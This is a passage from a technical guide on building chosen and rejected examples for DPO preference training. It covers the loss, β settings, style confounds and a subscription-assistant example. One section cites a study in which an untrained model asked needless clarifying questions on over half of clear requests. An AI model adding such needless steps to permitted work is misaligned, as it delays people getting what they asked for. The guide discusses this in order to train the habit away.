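# Designing chosen and rejected examples to train a custom behaviour with preference optimisation

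## How preference training works and when it is used for custom behaviour

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and training aims to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. AI companies train their general assistants on such pairs to make them more helpful and less harmful. Developers who build on those assistants use the same methods to train a specific behaviour they have chosen (the target behaviour), such as a brand's tone of voice, a habit of asking before acting, or a persona. Most work of this kind uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

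Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software draws one token, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers use its natural logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A response with a log-probability of −40 is about 22,000 times more likely than one at −50, because a difference of 10 means a factor of e<sup>10</sup>. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute them.

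The simplest way to teach a behaviour is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies prompts with one example response each, and training raises the probability of every token in the response, so the model learns to imitate it. A preference pair adds a rejected response, which shows what the model should stop doing and has no place in an SFT dataset. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) contains a typical pair, for a fictional company that wants an exuberant support agent. A customer asks when a gadget will arrive. The chosen response greets the customer as an "awesome friend", adds emojis and asks for the order number or email address. The rejected response reads, in full, "Provide your order number for delivery status." Both responses ask for the same kind of information and differ mostly in tone.

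### The DPO loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits its training data, and training consists of lowering it. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log \sigma(m)\bigr], \qquad m = \beta\,\bigl[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)\bigr], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>c</sub>* the chosen response and *y<sub>r</sub>* the rejected one. 𝒟 is the dataset of pairs, and 𝔼 means the average over it. π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability of response *y* after prompt *x* under the model being trained, which has weights θ. π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. β (beta) is a positive number that the developer sets. σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns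 any number into a value between 0 and 1. Δ(*y*), the log-ratio, is how much training has changed the log-probability of response *y*. The margin, *m*, is β(Δ(*y<sub>c</sub>*) − Δ(*y<sub>r</sub>*)). It is positive when training has made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

The formula comes out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure in which developers first train a reward model, a separate network that learns from preference pairs to score responses, and then train the language model to earn high scores without straying far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result about that second step. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score, the best possible model, π\*, satisfies

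$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives β log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) + β log *Z*(*x*). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options, puts the probability that a person prefers one response at σ of the difference between the two scores. Nobody can practically compute *Z*(*x*), since it is a sum over all possible responses, but it depends on the prompt alone and drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin in the DPO loss. The language model therefore doubles as its own reward model, and the developer needs neither a separate scoring network nor any sampling during training. The cancellation works only when both responses answer the same prompt, which gives a mathematical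 reason for the instruction in AWS's *DPO*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, to use one prompt for both.

The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does to the weights. Write *r̂<sub>c</sub>* and *r̂<sub>r</sub>* for the two β-scaled log-ratios, of the chosen and the rejected response. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\bigr)\right]$$

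Each training step moves against the gradient, which pushes the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(*r̂<sub>r</sub>* − *r̂<sub>c</sub>*) sets the strength of the push. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the trained model and the reference model are identical. It then shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows, or rises towards 1 if the model moves the wrong way, so the pairs the model still gets wrong dominate the update. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

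### One pair worked through

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training changes the log-probabilities of one pair as follows.

| Response | Reference model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50 | −45 | +5 |
| Rejected | −40 | −48 | −8 |

Before training, both changes are zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After training, the margin is 0.1 × (5 − (−8)) = 1.3 and the loss is −log σ(1.3), or about 0.241. The weight on this pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.21. The model initially gave the rejected response a probability 22,000 times that of the chosen one, but now the chosen response is about 20 times more likely.

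That reversal depends on these particular numbers. Had the chosen response risen only to −48 and the rejected one fallen to −43, the margin would be 0.5 and the loss would still have fallen, but the rejected response would remain about 150 times more likely. *Preference fine-tuning*, a guide from Together AI, which trains and hosts open models, defines "accuracy" as the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. If that reward is the log-ratio of DPO, this pair counts as a success. A developer who sees accuracy near 100% therefore still has to sample responses to find out whether the target behaviour appears. The loss can also fall when the chosen response becomes less likely. If the chosen response falls to −52 and the rejected one to −55, the margin is again 1.3. Such declines are common enough to be discussed separately later.

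### The reference model and β

The reference model is the baseline for all these changes. Without it, the loss would reward the model for any gap in probability between the two responses, including gaps that existed before training because one response was shorter or used more common words. The reference model doesn't change during training, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once for the whole dataset and avoid holding two models in memory, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models after pretraining.

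Beta controls how closely the trained model is held to this baseline, with lower values allowing larger changes. In the worked pair, the log-ratios moved apart by 13. With β at 0.5, that movement gives a margin of 6.5 and a weight of 0.0015, so the pair has almost stopped influencing the model. With β at 0.01, the margin is only 0.13 and the weight is 0.47, nearly its starting value, so the pair keeps changing the model. To reach a margin of 1.3, the log-ratios have to move apart by 2.6 at the higher setting and by 130 at the lower one. The formula for the best possible model implies the same thing, because dividing the score by a smaller β increases its effect on the probabilities. But β also multiplies the whole gradient, so a value of 0 stops the model from learning, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* warns.

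Providers' advice on the setting varies more than one would expect for a single formula:

- OpenAI accepts values from 0 to 2 and recommends starting around 1, although its own worked example runs at 0.1. It warns that values near 0 can produce overly specialised outputs.
- Together AI defaults to 0.1 and considers 0.05 to 0.9 useful.
- Google Cloud recommends 0.01 to 0.5, and a first run with the default.
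- AWS's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, which covers Amazon's own Nova models, advises starting at 0.1 and going lower if the model does not pick up the preference.

A first run at 0.1 is consistent with most of this. The best value depends on the model and the data, as Lambert notes, so developers have to find it by trial.

Several variants of DPO change the loss or the data. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the same pairs but aims for a fixed margin to limit overfitting. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) uses pairs and combines SFT with the comparison in one stage, without a reference model. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also uses pairs without a reference model, and it compares average log-probabilities per token with a required margin between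 them. Lambert judges that the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### Choosing between a prompt, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

The easiest way to get a custom behaviour without training is a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that an application places ahead of every conversation. A developer can rewrite it in a minute, and it is often enough. OpenAI produced the exuberant support answers in its demonstration by giving GPT-4.1 mini a system prompt that described an "outrageously friendly" agent, and the blunt ones with a prompt that ruled out empathy and politeness. The model could therefore already produce both styles. Under a plain prompt that described it only as a customer-support assistant, it averaged 2.5 on a friendliness scale from 0 to 4. Training here is meant to make the friendly manner the default, without the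 long instruction in every request.

Training is easier to justify when the prompt already contains the instruction but the model does not follow it reliably. OpenPipe, a fine-tuning company, reports that DPO cut the share of one customer's summaries that exceeded the word limit stated in the prompt from 31% to 7%. In a second customer's formatting task, the share of answers that highlighted the wrong words fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and in an information-extraction task the share with invented information fell from 12.7% to 3.0%. OpenPipe sells the service and gives no sample sizes, so these figures are best read as examples of what is possible. The company also warns that DPO is much harder to get right than SFT and does not always do better.

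The provider guides agree on two situations that favour preference pairs. The first is when a quality has no single correct answer, such as tone, politeness or appropriateness, and people find it easier to choose between two responses than to write the ideal one. The second is when the developer can name a specific failure. Together AI recommends using that failure as the rejected response and the desired behaviour as the chosen one, and AWS recommends DPO when a model needs to avoid specific undesirable behaviours. The second situation is the stronger reason to use preference pairs, because OpenAI and Microsoft's Foundry guide both list tone as a good use of SFT as well as DPO, and Microsoft advises most customers to begin with SFT. A developer who has good examples and no particular fault to remove gains little from adding rejected responses.

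Reinforcement learning suits behaviour that a program can score. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the version that cloud providers sell, the model writes new responses during training and a grader scores each one. Microsoft recommends it for fields such as mathematics and chemistry, where experts would agree on the answer. In a shorter comparison for developers, Microsoft (2026) rates its computing cost as high, compared with moderate for DPO and low for SFT. Reinforcement learning can also train some of the behaviour that DPO is used for, such as tone. AWS's *Customization techniques* says that the grader can be another language model, and OpenAI has used a language model to score friendliness. A developer who trusts such a grader could train against it directly, though this would cost more than DPO. With DPO, the developer can inspect every response before training begins.

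These methods can be combined, and the provider guides most consistently advise running SFT first when the target behaviour is far from what the model already does. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* strongly recommends one or two passes of SFT over the chosen responses before preference tuning. Together AI limits the advice to data that differs substantially from the base model's pretraining data. SFT helps because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two responses. If the model would almost never produce the chosen response, training can reach a large margin by suppressing the rejected one while the target behaviour stays rare. SFT raises the probability of the chosen responses directly. OpenAI adds that DPO is then more stable because it has smaller weight changes to make. The SFT model becomes the reference model for DPO, as in the original method.

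### Where preference tuning is available in late 2026

OpenAI, whose guides many developers learned from, is phasing out fine-tuning. It closed the service to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026, and active existing customers can start jobs only until 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with all their fine-tuned versions, shut down on 14 January 2027. Microsoft sells DPO on the same family of models under a different timetable. Under one Microsoft schedule, the GPT-4.1 base models retire on 14 October 2026, after which only existing customers can train them, until April 2027 at the earliest.

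Other providers still offer preference tuning. Google Cloud offers it for its Gemini models and uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its sample job. Amazon offers DPO for its Nova models and for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) added OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen and Llama models to the list in March. Together AI trains open models with DPO, and Fireworks AI's *Preference Optimization with DPO or ORPO* describes a managed service for both methods. Developers with their own hardware don't need a provider, since the loss takes four lines of code in Lambert's textbook.

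## What a pair teaches is the difference between its two responses

The DPO loss compares the chosen and rejected responses by subtraction, so qualities that both share mostly cancel out. If both responses are polite, the pair gives the model little reason to become more polite. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea exact with a formula for the model that training would produce at the lowest possible loss.

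### The ratio formula

For a given prompt *x*, let π<sub>c</sub>(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the chosen response is *y*, and π<sub>r</sub>(*y* | *x*) the probability that the rejected response is *y*. The model with the lowest loss, π\*, is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The ∝ sign means the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Training starts from the reference model and multiplies each response's probability by its chosen-to-rejected ratio raised to the power 1/β. A response that is equally common among the chosen and rejected examples has a ratio of 1, so it gets no boost, however good it is.

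Pan and colleagues prove the result by showing that the derivative of the loss is zero at this distribution. A shorter argument treats the loss as a guessing task. Take two responses, *a* and *b*, one from the chosen side and one from the rejected side, and guess which is which. The case for *a* being the chosen one has a probability proportional to π<sub>c</sub>(*a*)π<sub>r</sub>(*b*), and the opposite case π<sub>c</sub>(*b*)π<sub>r</sub>(*a*). The logarithm of the odds on *a* is therefore

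$$\log\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_r(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_c(b)}{\pi_r(b)}$$

DPO uses the standard loss for this kind of guess, with the margin β[Δ(*a*) − Δ(*b*)] as the guessed log-odds. The loss is lowest when these log-odds are correct for every pair, which happens when βΔ(*y*) equals log(π<sub>c</sub>/π<sub>r</sub>) plus a constant. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives the formula, which has the same form as the RLHF result in the previous section, with log(π<sub>c</sub>/π<sub>r</sub>) in place of the reward model's score.

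The formula does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, but it has other conditions. The chosen and rejected responses must be independent given the prompt, and they aren't if a developer writes one by editing the other. Training must reach the minimum, and the model must be able to set the probability of each response separately. There must also be enough data to estimate the ratios. In a real dataset most responses occur once, on one side only, so their ratios are infinite or zero and the loss can keep falling indefinitely. The formula is more useful for features that recur across many responses, though even there it predicts the direction of change better than its size.

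### An example with two features

Suppose a developer wants a model to ask a clarifying question before acting. In this invented dataset, 90% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones ask first. The model that wrote the chosen responses also uses a lot of emojis, so they appear in 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. The reference model asks first in 10% of its responses and uses emojis in 10%, and the two features are independent.

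The formula then applies to each feature separately. It is simplest in odds, the share of responses with the feature divided by the share without it:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\left(\frac{\text{odds among chosen}}{\text{odds among rejected}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Both features start at odds of 1/9. For clarifying questions, the odds are 9 in chosen responses and 1/9 in rejected ones, a ratio of 81. For emojis, the odds are 4 and 1/4, a ratio of 16.

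| | Asks first | Uses emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 90% | 64% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 99.9% | 96.6% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At β = 1, the model asks first exactly as often as the chosen responses do. Pan and colleagues point out that, in general, when β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the optimum is the distribution of chosen responses. Emojis, which the developer never wanted, rise from 10% of responses to 64%. They stop short of 80% because the rejected responses contain more emojis than the reference model's own responses do.

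At β = 0.1 the ratios are raised to the tenth power, and a response without emojis would appear about once in 120 billion, so the distinction between the strong target and the weaker side effect disappears. Pan and colleagues note that β values from 0.03 to 0.1 are common. Real runs, however, stop far short of this optimum. To reach it, the log-ratios of two responses that differ only in whether they ask first would have to move apart by (log 81)/0.1, or about 44. In the worked pair of the previous section they moved apart by 13. The weight on such a pair also falls to about 0.01 by the optimum, which slows the approach. The result after one or two passes over the data therefore depends heavily on how fast each feature rises and when the developer stops.

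### Pairs give a direction and no stopping point

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) studied whether weak models' answers can improve a stronger model. One of their tests isolated a single difference between responses, the number of bolded sections. They added a request for bolded sections to ordinary prompts and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with an exact number of them, using a program to check the count. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the bolded sections in its responses to new prompts.

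| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |

After training on chosen responses with three headings, the model averaged either 81.1 or 6.1 headings, depending on the rejected responses they were paired with. The model started at an average of 5.9, so SFT on responses with three headings moved it down towards three. DPO with three headings chosen over two moved it up, beyond any number in the data. In one response to a question about graph theory, the trained model put nearly every word in bold.

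An overshoot this large is probably unusual. Geng and colleagues tried several training settings and kept the one that did best on a validation set, which would favour extreme runs if "best" meant the most headings. Their β of 5 or 10 was also less restrictive than it looks, because they divided log-probabilities by response length. For a 500-token response, it corresponds to 0.01 or 0.02 in the ordinary loss. The SFT run on responses with nine headings also rose to 24.6 headings, which imitation alone does not explain. Even so, the reversed and equal pairs clearly show that the sign of the difference decided whether headings increased, decreased or stayed about the same.

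Mild examples can therefore change a custom behaviour more than the developer intended. If a developer pairs slightly warm responses with cold ones to make an assistant slightly warmer, the pairs train the model to be warmer but don't limit how warm it becomes. To set an upper limit, the developer also needs some pairs in which the rejected response is too warm.

### Confounds

In the headings example, the experimenters knew how the two responses differed. Usually nobody does, and the difference a developer has in mind may be minor. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics pairs with every combination of right and wrong final answers. The untrained model scored about 71.1% on mathematics tests, and the trained versions scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Training the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones worked best,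 but even the reverse improved its score. Some of this may be noise, as the gains are only one or two points. Still, if the pairs had mainly taught correctness, reversing the labels should have lowered the score.

A confound is an unintended difference that regularly separates chosen from rejected responses. The target behaviour can itself create one. If the model should ask before acting, the chosen responses are short questions and the rejected ones are long attempts at the task, so the pairs also train the model to be brief. OpenAI's customer-support pair in the previous section differs in friendliness, length and emojis, so a developer who wants only the friendly wording also gets the changes in length and emojis. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the trained model may learn any of the first model's habits.

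Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose a simple measure of how serious a confound is: the accuracy with which someone could pick out the chosen response from that feature alone, tossing a coin when both responses have it or neither does. For responses written independently, this accuracy is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

where *p<sub>c</sub>* and *p<sub>r</sub>* are the shares of chosen and rejected responses with the feature. An uninformative feature scores 50%. In the example above, emojis score 80% and the target behaviour 90%. The overall figure can hide a problem, though. If chosen responses use more lists on coding questions and fewer on personal ones, the two gaps can cancel in the total, and the model can still learn both. Developers should therefore check each type of prompt separately.

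Curci and colleagues measured such gaps by rewriting the responses in an existing preference dataset, using a larger model for the chosen side and a smaller one from the same family for the rejected side. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. With two Gemma 2 models, it was longer in 87%, by a median of 723 characters. In the original dataset, which mixed responses from many models and used a language model as judge, the figures were 55% and 64 characters.

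Pairs from the OLMo 2 family had almost no length gap, but formatting still distinguished the chosen responses from the rejected ones. On mathematics word problems, a classifier that used only formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one OLMo 2 pair. For another pair of models, it did so 100% of the time.

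Models trained on these datasets also performed worse. A small OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average when trained on the original dataset, but lost 0.1 when trained on the single-pair versions. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models tested, though results stayed well below those from the judged data. Curci and colleagues did not edit the style features directly, so their evidence that style caused the shortfall is indirect.

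Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, come closer to a controlled comparison, because they trained on the same texts with different labels. For 60,000 prompts, they collected one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B. When they trained Llama 2 7B with Gemma's response always marked as chosen, five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were emoji tokens, and most of the others were markup for bold text and bullet points. Its win rate against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. When a reward model picked the better response in each pair, Gemma supplied only about 70% of the chosen responses, and the win rate rose to 11.5%. Part of that improvement presumably comes from better judgements of quality, but the chosen response also no longer always had Gemma's style.

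Models also learn differences in warmth and tone from the pairs. Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o mini to name the three most prominent differences within each of 200 training pairs, and then between a model's answers before and after training. The two distributions were similar, both for intended qualities such as helpfulness and unintended ones such as friendliness, empathy and humour. A developer could run the same check on the training pairs before training, since the most common differences in the data predict fairly well what the model will learn.

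*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence from inside the model. The study trained a small add-on that adjusts a frozen model's internal features, many of which have a describable meaning, such as list formatting or honesty. In a 2-billion-parameter model, training on a popular preference dataset raised the share of active features that concern style by 155% and lowered the share that concern ethics, safety and honesty by 44%. In a 9-billion-parameter model, the style share rose by 256% and the other fell by 54%. Switching off the add-on's changes to style features raised the training loss far more than switching off the others. The study used SimPO and an add-on instead of DPO on the full weights, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary training.

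### Why confounds are hard to remove

Collecting more pairs in the same way does not stop DPO from learning an irrelevant feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. The feature may be more common in chosen responses, or it may vary with the target, so that the pairs that differ most in the target also differ most in, say, warmth. Both result from how the developer produced the pairs, so a larger sample reproduces them.

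Correcting one confound can leave others untouched. In the *BA-DPO* (2026) experiments, a second bias remained after correcting for length. The effect of length is easy to underestimate from the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which DPO's implicit reward was only weakly related to length on the training pairs, but substantially related to it on the trained model's own responses. Automated judges can also add biases. On the RM-Bench test, the top-ranked reward model picked the better answer 89% of the time on easy pairs, where style favours that answer, and 46.6% of the time on hard pairs, which is worse than chance.

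Confounds can also make DPO penalise correct content. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) first trained a model on new documents, then used DPO to help it answer questions about them, with the reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was already factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. DPO still made these answers less likely, including their correct facts, and accuracy did not improve.

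The remedy was to reverse the labels on the style-only pairs and weight those pairs so that the style differences cancelled across the dataset. If one third of the pairs contain a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets half the weight of a normal one. Accuracy then improved with the same reference answers. However, the reversal also directly rewards the model's correct answers, which may explain part of the gain. The proof that style cancels covers only the start of training.

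Moya and colleagues instead add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the irrelevant feature. Each response is equally likely to be marked as chosen. A tie has no effect if the model is indifferent between the two responses, but if the model favours one, the tie pushes it back towards indifference. Developers can therefore save computation by keeping only the ties on which the model's preference is strongest. They still have to know which feature to vary.

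### Effects on responses and prompts outside the data

The ratio formula treats every response as a separate entry in a table. Under the same simplification, Pan and colleagues prove that a response which never appears in the data keeps its probability during training. A real network behaved very differently in the bold-heading experiment, where the model went on to write 81 headings although no DPO training response had more than three.

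The reason is that the same weights produce the probabilities of all responses to all prompts. A small training step of size η on one pair changes the log-probability of any other response *y′* to any other prompt *x′* by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_r-\hat r_c)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\bigr]$$

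This follows from the gradient in the previous section. The dot product is positive when the weight changes that favour the chosen response over the rejected one also make *y′* more likely, and negative when they make it less likely. It would be zero only if those changes had no effect on *y′*, which is unlikely when the responses share a language, a format or a tone.

Moya and colleagues analyse a simplified model that shows how this can lead to overshooting. In it, the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, with the same weights for every response. Suppose one feature is the number of headings. Training the model to prefer three headings to two raises the weight on that feature. Each additional heading then multiplies a response's probability by the same factor, so a response with eighty headings benefits far more than the chosen response did. Llama is more complicated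 internally, but its behaviour is consistent with this explanation.

Developers depend on this spread, because they want a few thousand pairs to change the model's responses to prompts they never wrote. But it can also affect tasks they did not intend to change. Huang and Goyal's Llama 2 model fell from 23.3% to 18.6% on a set of school mathematics problems after training on the chat pairs in which Gemma's response was always the chosen one. When they used the reward model's labels for the same texts, it scored 22.2%. By contrast, when Lee and colleagues trained only on mathematics, using increasingly capable models for the chosen responses steadily improved performance on science and programming but barely changed the mathematics scores.

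## Turning a described behaviour into a set of preference pairs

Developers usually start with a sentence such as "the assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous". To turn it into training data, they have to decide which requests count as ambiguous, what a good question looks like and what the assistant should do when a request is clear. The running example is an invented assistant that manages customers' subscriptions for a streaming company. It should ask one clarifying question when a request is ambiguous and otherwise answer directly.

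Without training, a model can ask needless questions and also fail to ask necessary ones. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), an untrained model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It was right 78.2% of the time, slightly less often than a version that never asked (79.2%). Pairs that only rewarded asking might fix the missed questions but make needless ones more common, so the description has to cover both when to ask and when not to.

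### Writing the specification

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) divides each trained behaviour into a trigger (the context that should elicit it) and a reaction (what the model then does). The same division works for the subscription assistant, with two more rows for cases that a short description leaves open.

| Part | Subscription assistant |
|---|---|
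| Trigger | The request has at least two plausible meanings that call for different actions, and neither the account record nor the conversation settles which one the customer intends. |
| Response | One question of at most 25 words that names the options. The assistant takes no action until the customer replies. |
| Near misses (answer directly) | The customer has only one plan. The customer misspells the plan's name. An earlier message names the plan. Any sensible answer would do, as in "recommend a film". |
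| Exceptions | If the reply is still unclear, the assistant passes the conversation to a person. If the customer reports a stolen account, the assistant locks it first and asks afterwards. |

Near misses are prompts that look like the trigger but should not set off the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues had to spell out many of them when they steered a model towards Italian food with a written instruction instead of training. The instruction applies when a user leaves the choice of food open. It excludes requests for another cuisine, stories in which characters eat, and answers in which food is a minor detail. Whether the trigger is present depends only on the user's message. A rule like this is also useful for training data, because the developer can sort prompts before anyone writes a response.

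The subscription assistant also needs the account record, since the same words can be ambiguous from one customer and clear from another. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) makes this point about clarifying questions in general. If the training prompts left out the record, the model could not tell the two customers apart.

The specification also must define which responses count as the behaviour. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "Why can it fly?", asked after a conversation that mentioned both a helicopter and an owl. They accepted a clarifying question, a hedged answer that named at least one of the two, or a confident answer that covered both. DPO raised the share of acceptable responses from 13.5% to 96.5%. But only 60% of the trained model's responses were clarifying questions, and 36% were hedged answers, which would fail under the stricter rule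 for the subscription assistant.

### Collecting trigger and control prompts

The developer now needs prompts that contain the trigger and control prompts that do not, including plenty of near misses. Real customer messages can supply these, but ambiguous ones may be rare. Szablewski and colleagues searched existing datasets. A language model first labelled between 7,000 and 20,000 items, until it had found at least 1,000 with the trigger and 1,000 without. The researchers converted these items into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and trained a simple classifier on them. They then used the classifier to search the full dataset using little compute.

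Another method is to start with clear requests and make them ambiguous. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this with questions about images in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*. GPT-4 removed identifying details from clear questions, or replaced a name with a similar word or a typing error. The researchers still had the original question, so they knew what the imagined user meant and could check whether a clarifying question asked about the right thing. For the subscription assistant, deleting "Music" from "cancel my Music plan" makes the request ambiguous, and the original serves as a nearly identical control prompt.

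Prompts should otherwise vary as much as real ones do. NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, a guide to its own data-generation software, advises developers to keep seed prompts representative of the target capability and diverse in difficulty. Variety also prevents the model from learning shortcuts, such as asking for clarification whenever a request is short because all the ambiguous requests in the data were short. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, addressed a similar problem in pairs of harmful and sound advice. The harmful response recommended something dangerous in half of their items and discouraged something necessary in the other half, so a model could not identify it by checking whether it recommended action. The subscription data should likewise include long ambiguous requests and short clear ones, with both ambiguous and clear requests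 appearing late in conversations as well as at the start.

It is less certain how much variety the trigger prompts need. Ellinger and Groh trained only on "Why can it fly?", in five languages and with many combinations of objects, and tested on seven other questions, such as "Why is it loud?". The large improvement was on these new questions, so a narrow set of prompts was enough for the behaviour to generalise to them. But two objects fitted the question in every test conversation, so the result does not show whether the model would still answer directly when only one did.

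### One pair and its mirror image

The first column of this table is a complete preference pair for the subscription assistant. The second is a control pair made from the same material.

| | Trigger pair | Control pair |
|---|---|---|
| Account record | Music and Video plans, both active | Music and Video plans, both active |
| Request | "Please cancel my plan." | "Please cancel my Music plan." |
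| Chosen response | "Which plan should I cancel, Music or Video?" | "I'll cancel your Music plan now." |
| Rejected response | "I'll cancel your Music plan now." | "Which plan should I cancel, Music or Video?" |

The two pairs contain the same two responses with the labels swapped, so a response's length, tone and wording do not predict its label. To get both pairs right, the model has to use the request. The swap is even more useful for longer tasks, where it counteracts the length confound described in the previous section. Control pairs also limit how far the behaviour spreads, which a later section covers. Another section compares other rejected responses for the trigger pair, such as one that asks three questions at once.

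Jian and colleagues built their data in this two-sided way. For ambiguous questions, the chosen response was a clarifying question and the rejected one was the model's direct answer. For clear questions, the chosen response was the correct answer and the rejected one was an unnecessary clarifying question, which they obtained by making the model begin its response with a phrase such as "Are you referring to". After SFT, their 13-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 45.5% of the ambiguous questions, and DPO raised this to 54.1%. The model did not become less selective, as the share of its clarifying questions that concerned ambiguous prompts rose slightly, from 92.4% to 93.9%.

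### OpenAI's brand-voice demonstration

OpenAI's June 2025 guide shows the whole process for a simpler behaviour, the exuberant tone of the fictional Good Vibes Corp. It starts with 10 customer questions about topics such as delivery, returns and gift wrapping. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 49 related questions for each, for a total of 500. The same model then answered every question twice, in separate calls, once under the friendly system prompt from the first section and once under the blunt one. In the training data, the plain customer-support prompt replaces both, so that the model learns to be friendly without being told to.

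OpenAI trained on 400 of the pairs, going through them twice with β at 0.1, and kept 50 for validation and 50 for testing. GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 (rude or unhelpful) to 4 (highly enthusiastic). The average score rose from 2.525 for the original model to about 2.975 for the trained one. A score of 3 means a warm reply with at least one emoji, exclamation mark or upbeat phrase. The one sample reply from the trained model fits that description. It begins "Hi! I'd be happy to help with that" and contains no emojis, so it is much calmer than the chosen responses.

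The friendly and blunt answers have other unintended differences besides length and emojis. In the pair OpenAI prints, the friendly answer also puts words in capitals, thanks the customer and accepts an email address in place of an order number. OpenAI sampled the friendly answers at a temperature of 0.7 and the blunt ones at 0.3. Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen, so the friendly answers probably have more varied wording too. The judge cannot separate these differences from friendliness, because its scale gives credit for emojis and exclamation marks.

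The sample replies also show a change that the judge did not score. When asked about faster delivery, the original model replied that it depends on the store's policies and suggested contacting the store. The trained model replied as if it were the store and promised to check the order's status. A developer whose assistant has no access to orders would need to catch this change before release.

The use of blunt rejected responses may explain the modest gain. The original model was already polite, so it had little bluntness to unlearn. None of the pairs directly compared its usual polite manner with the exuberance the company wanted.

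### Writing the two responses separately

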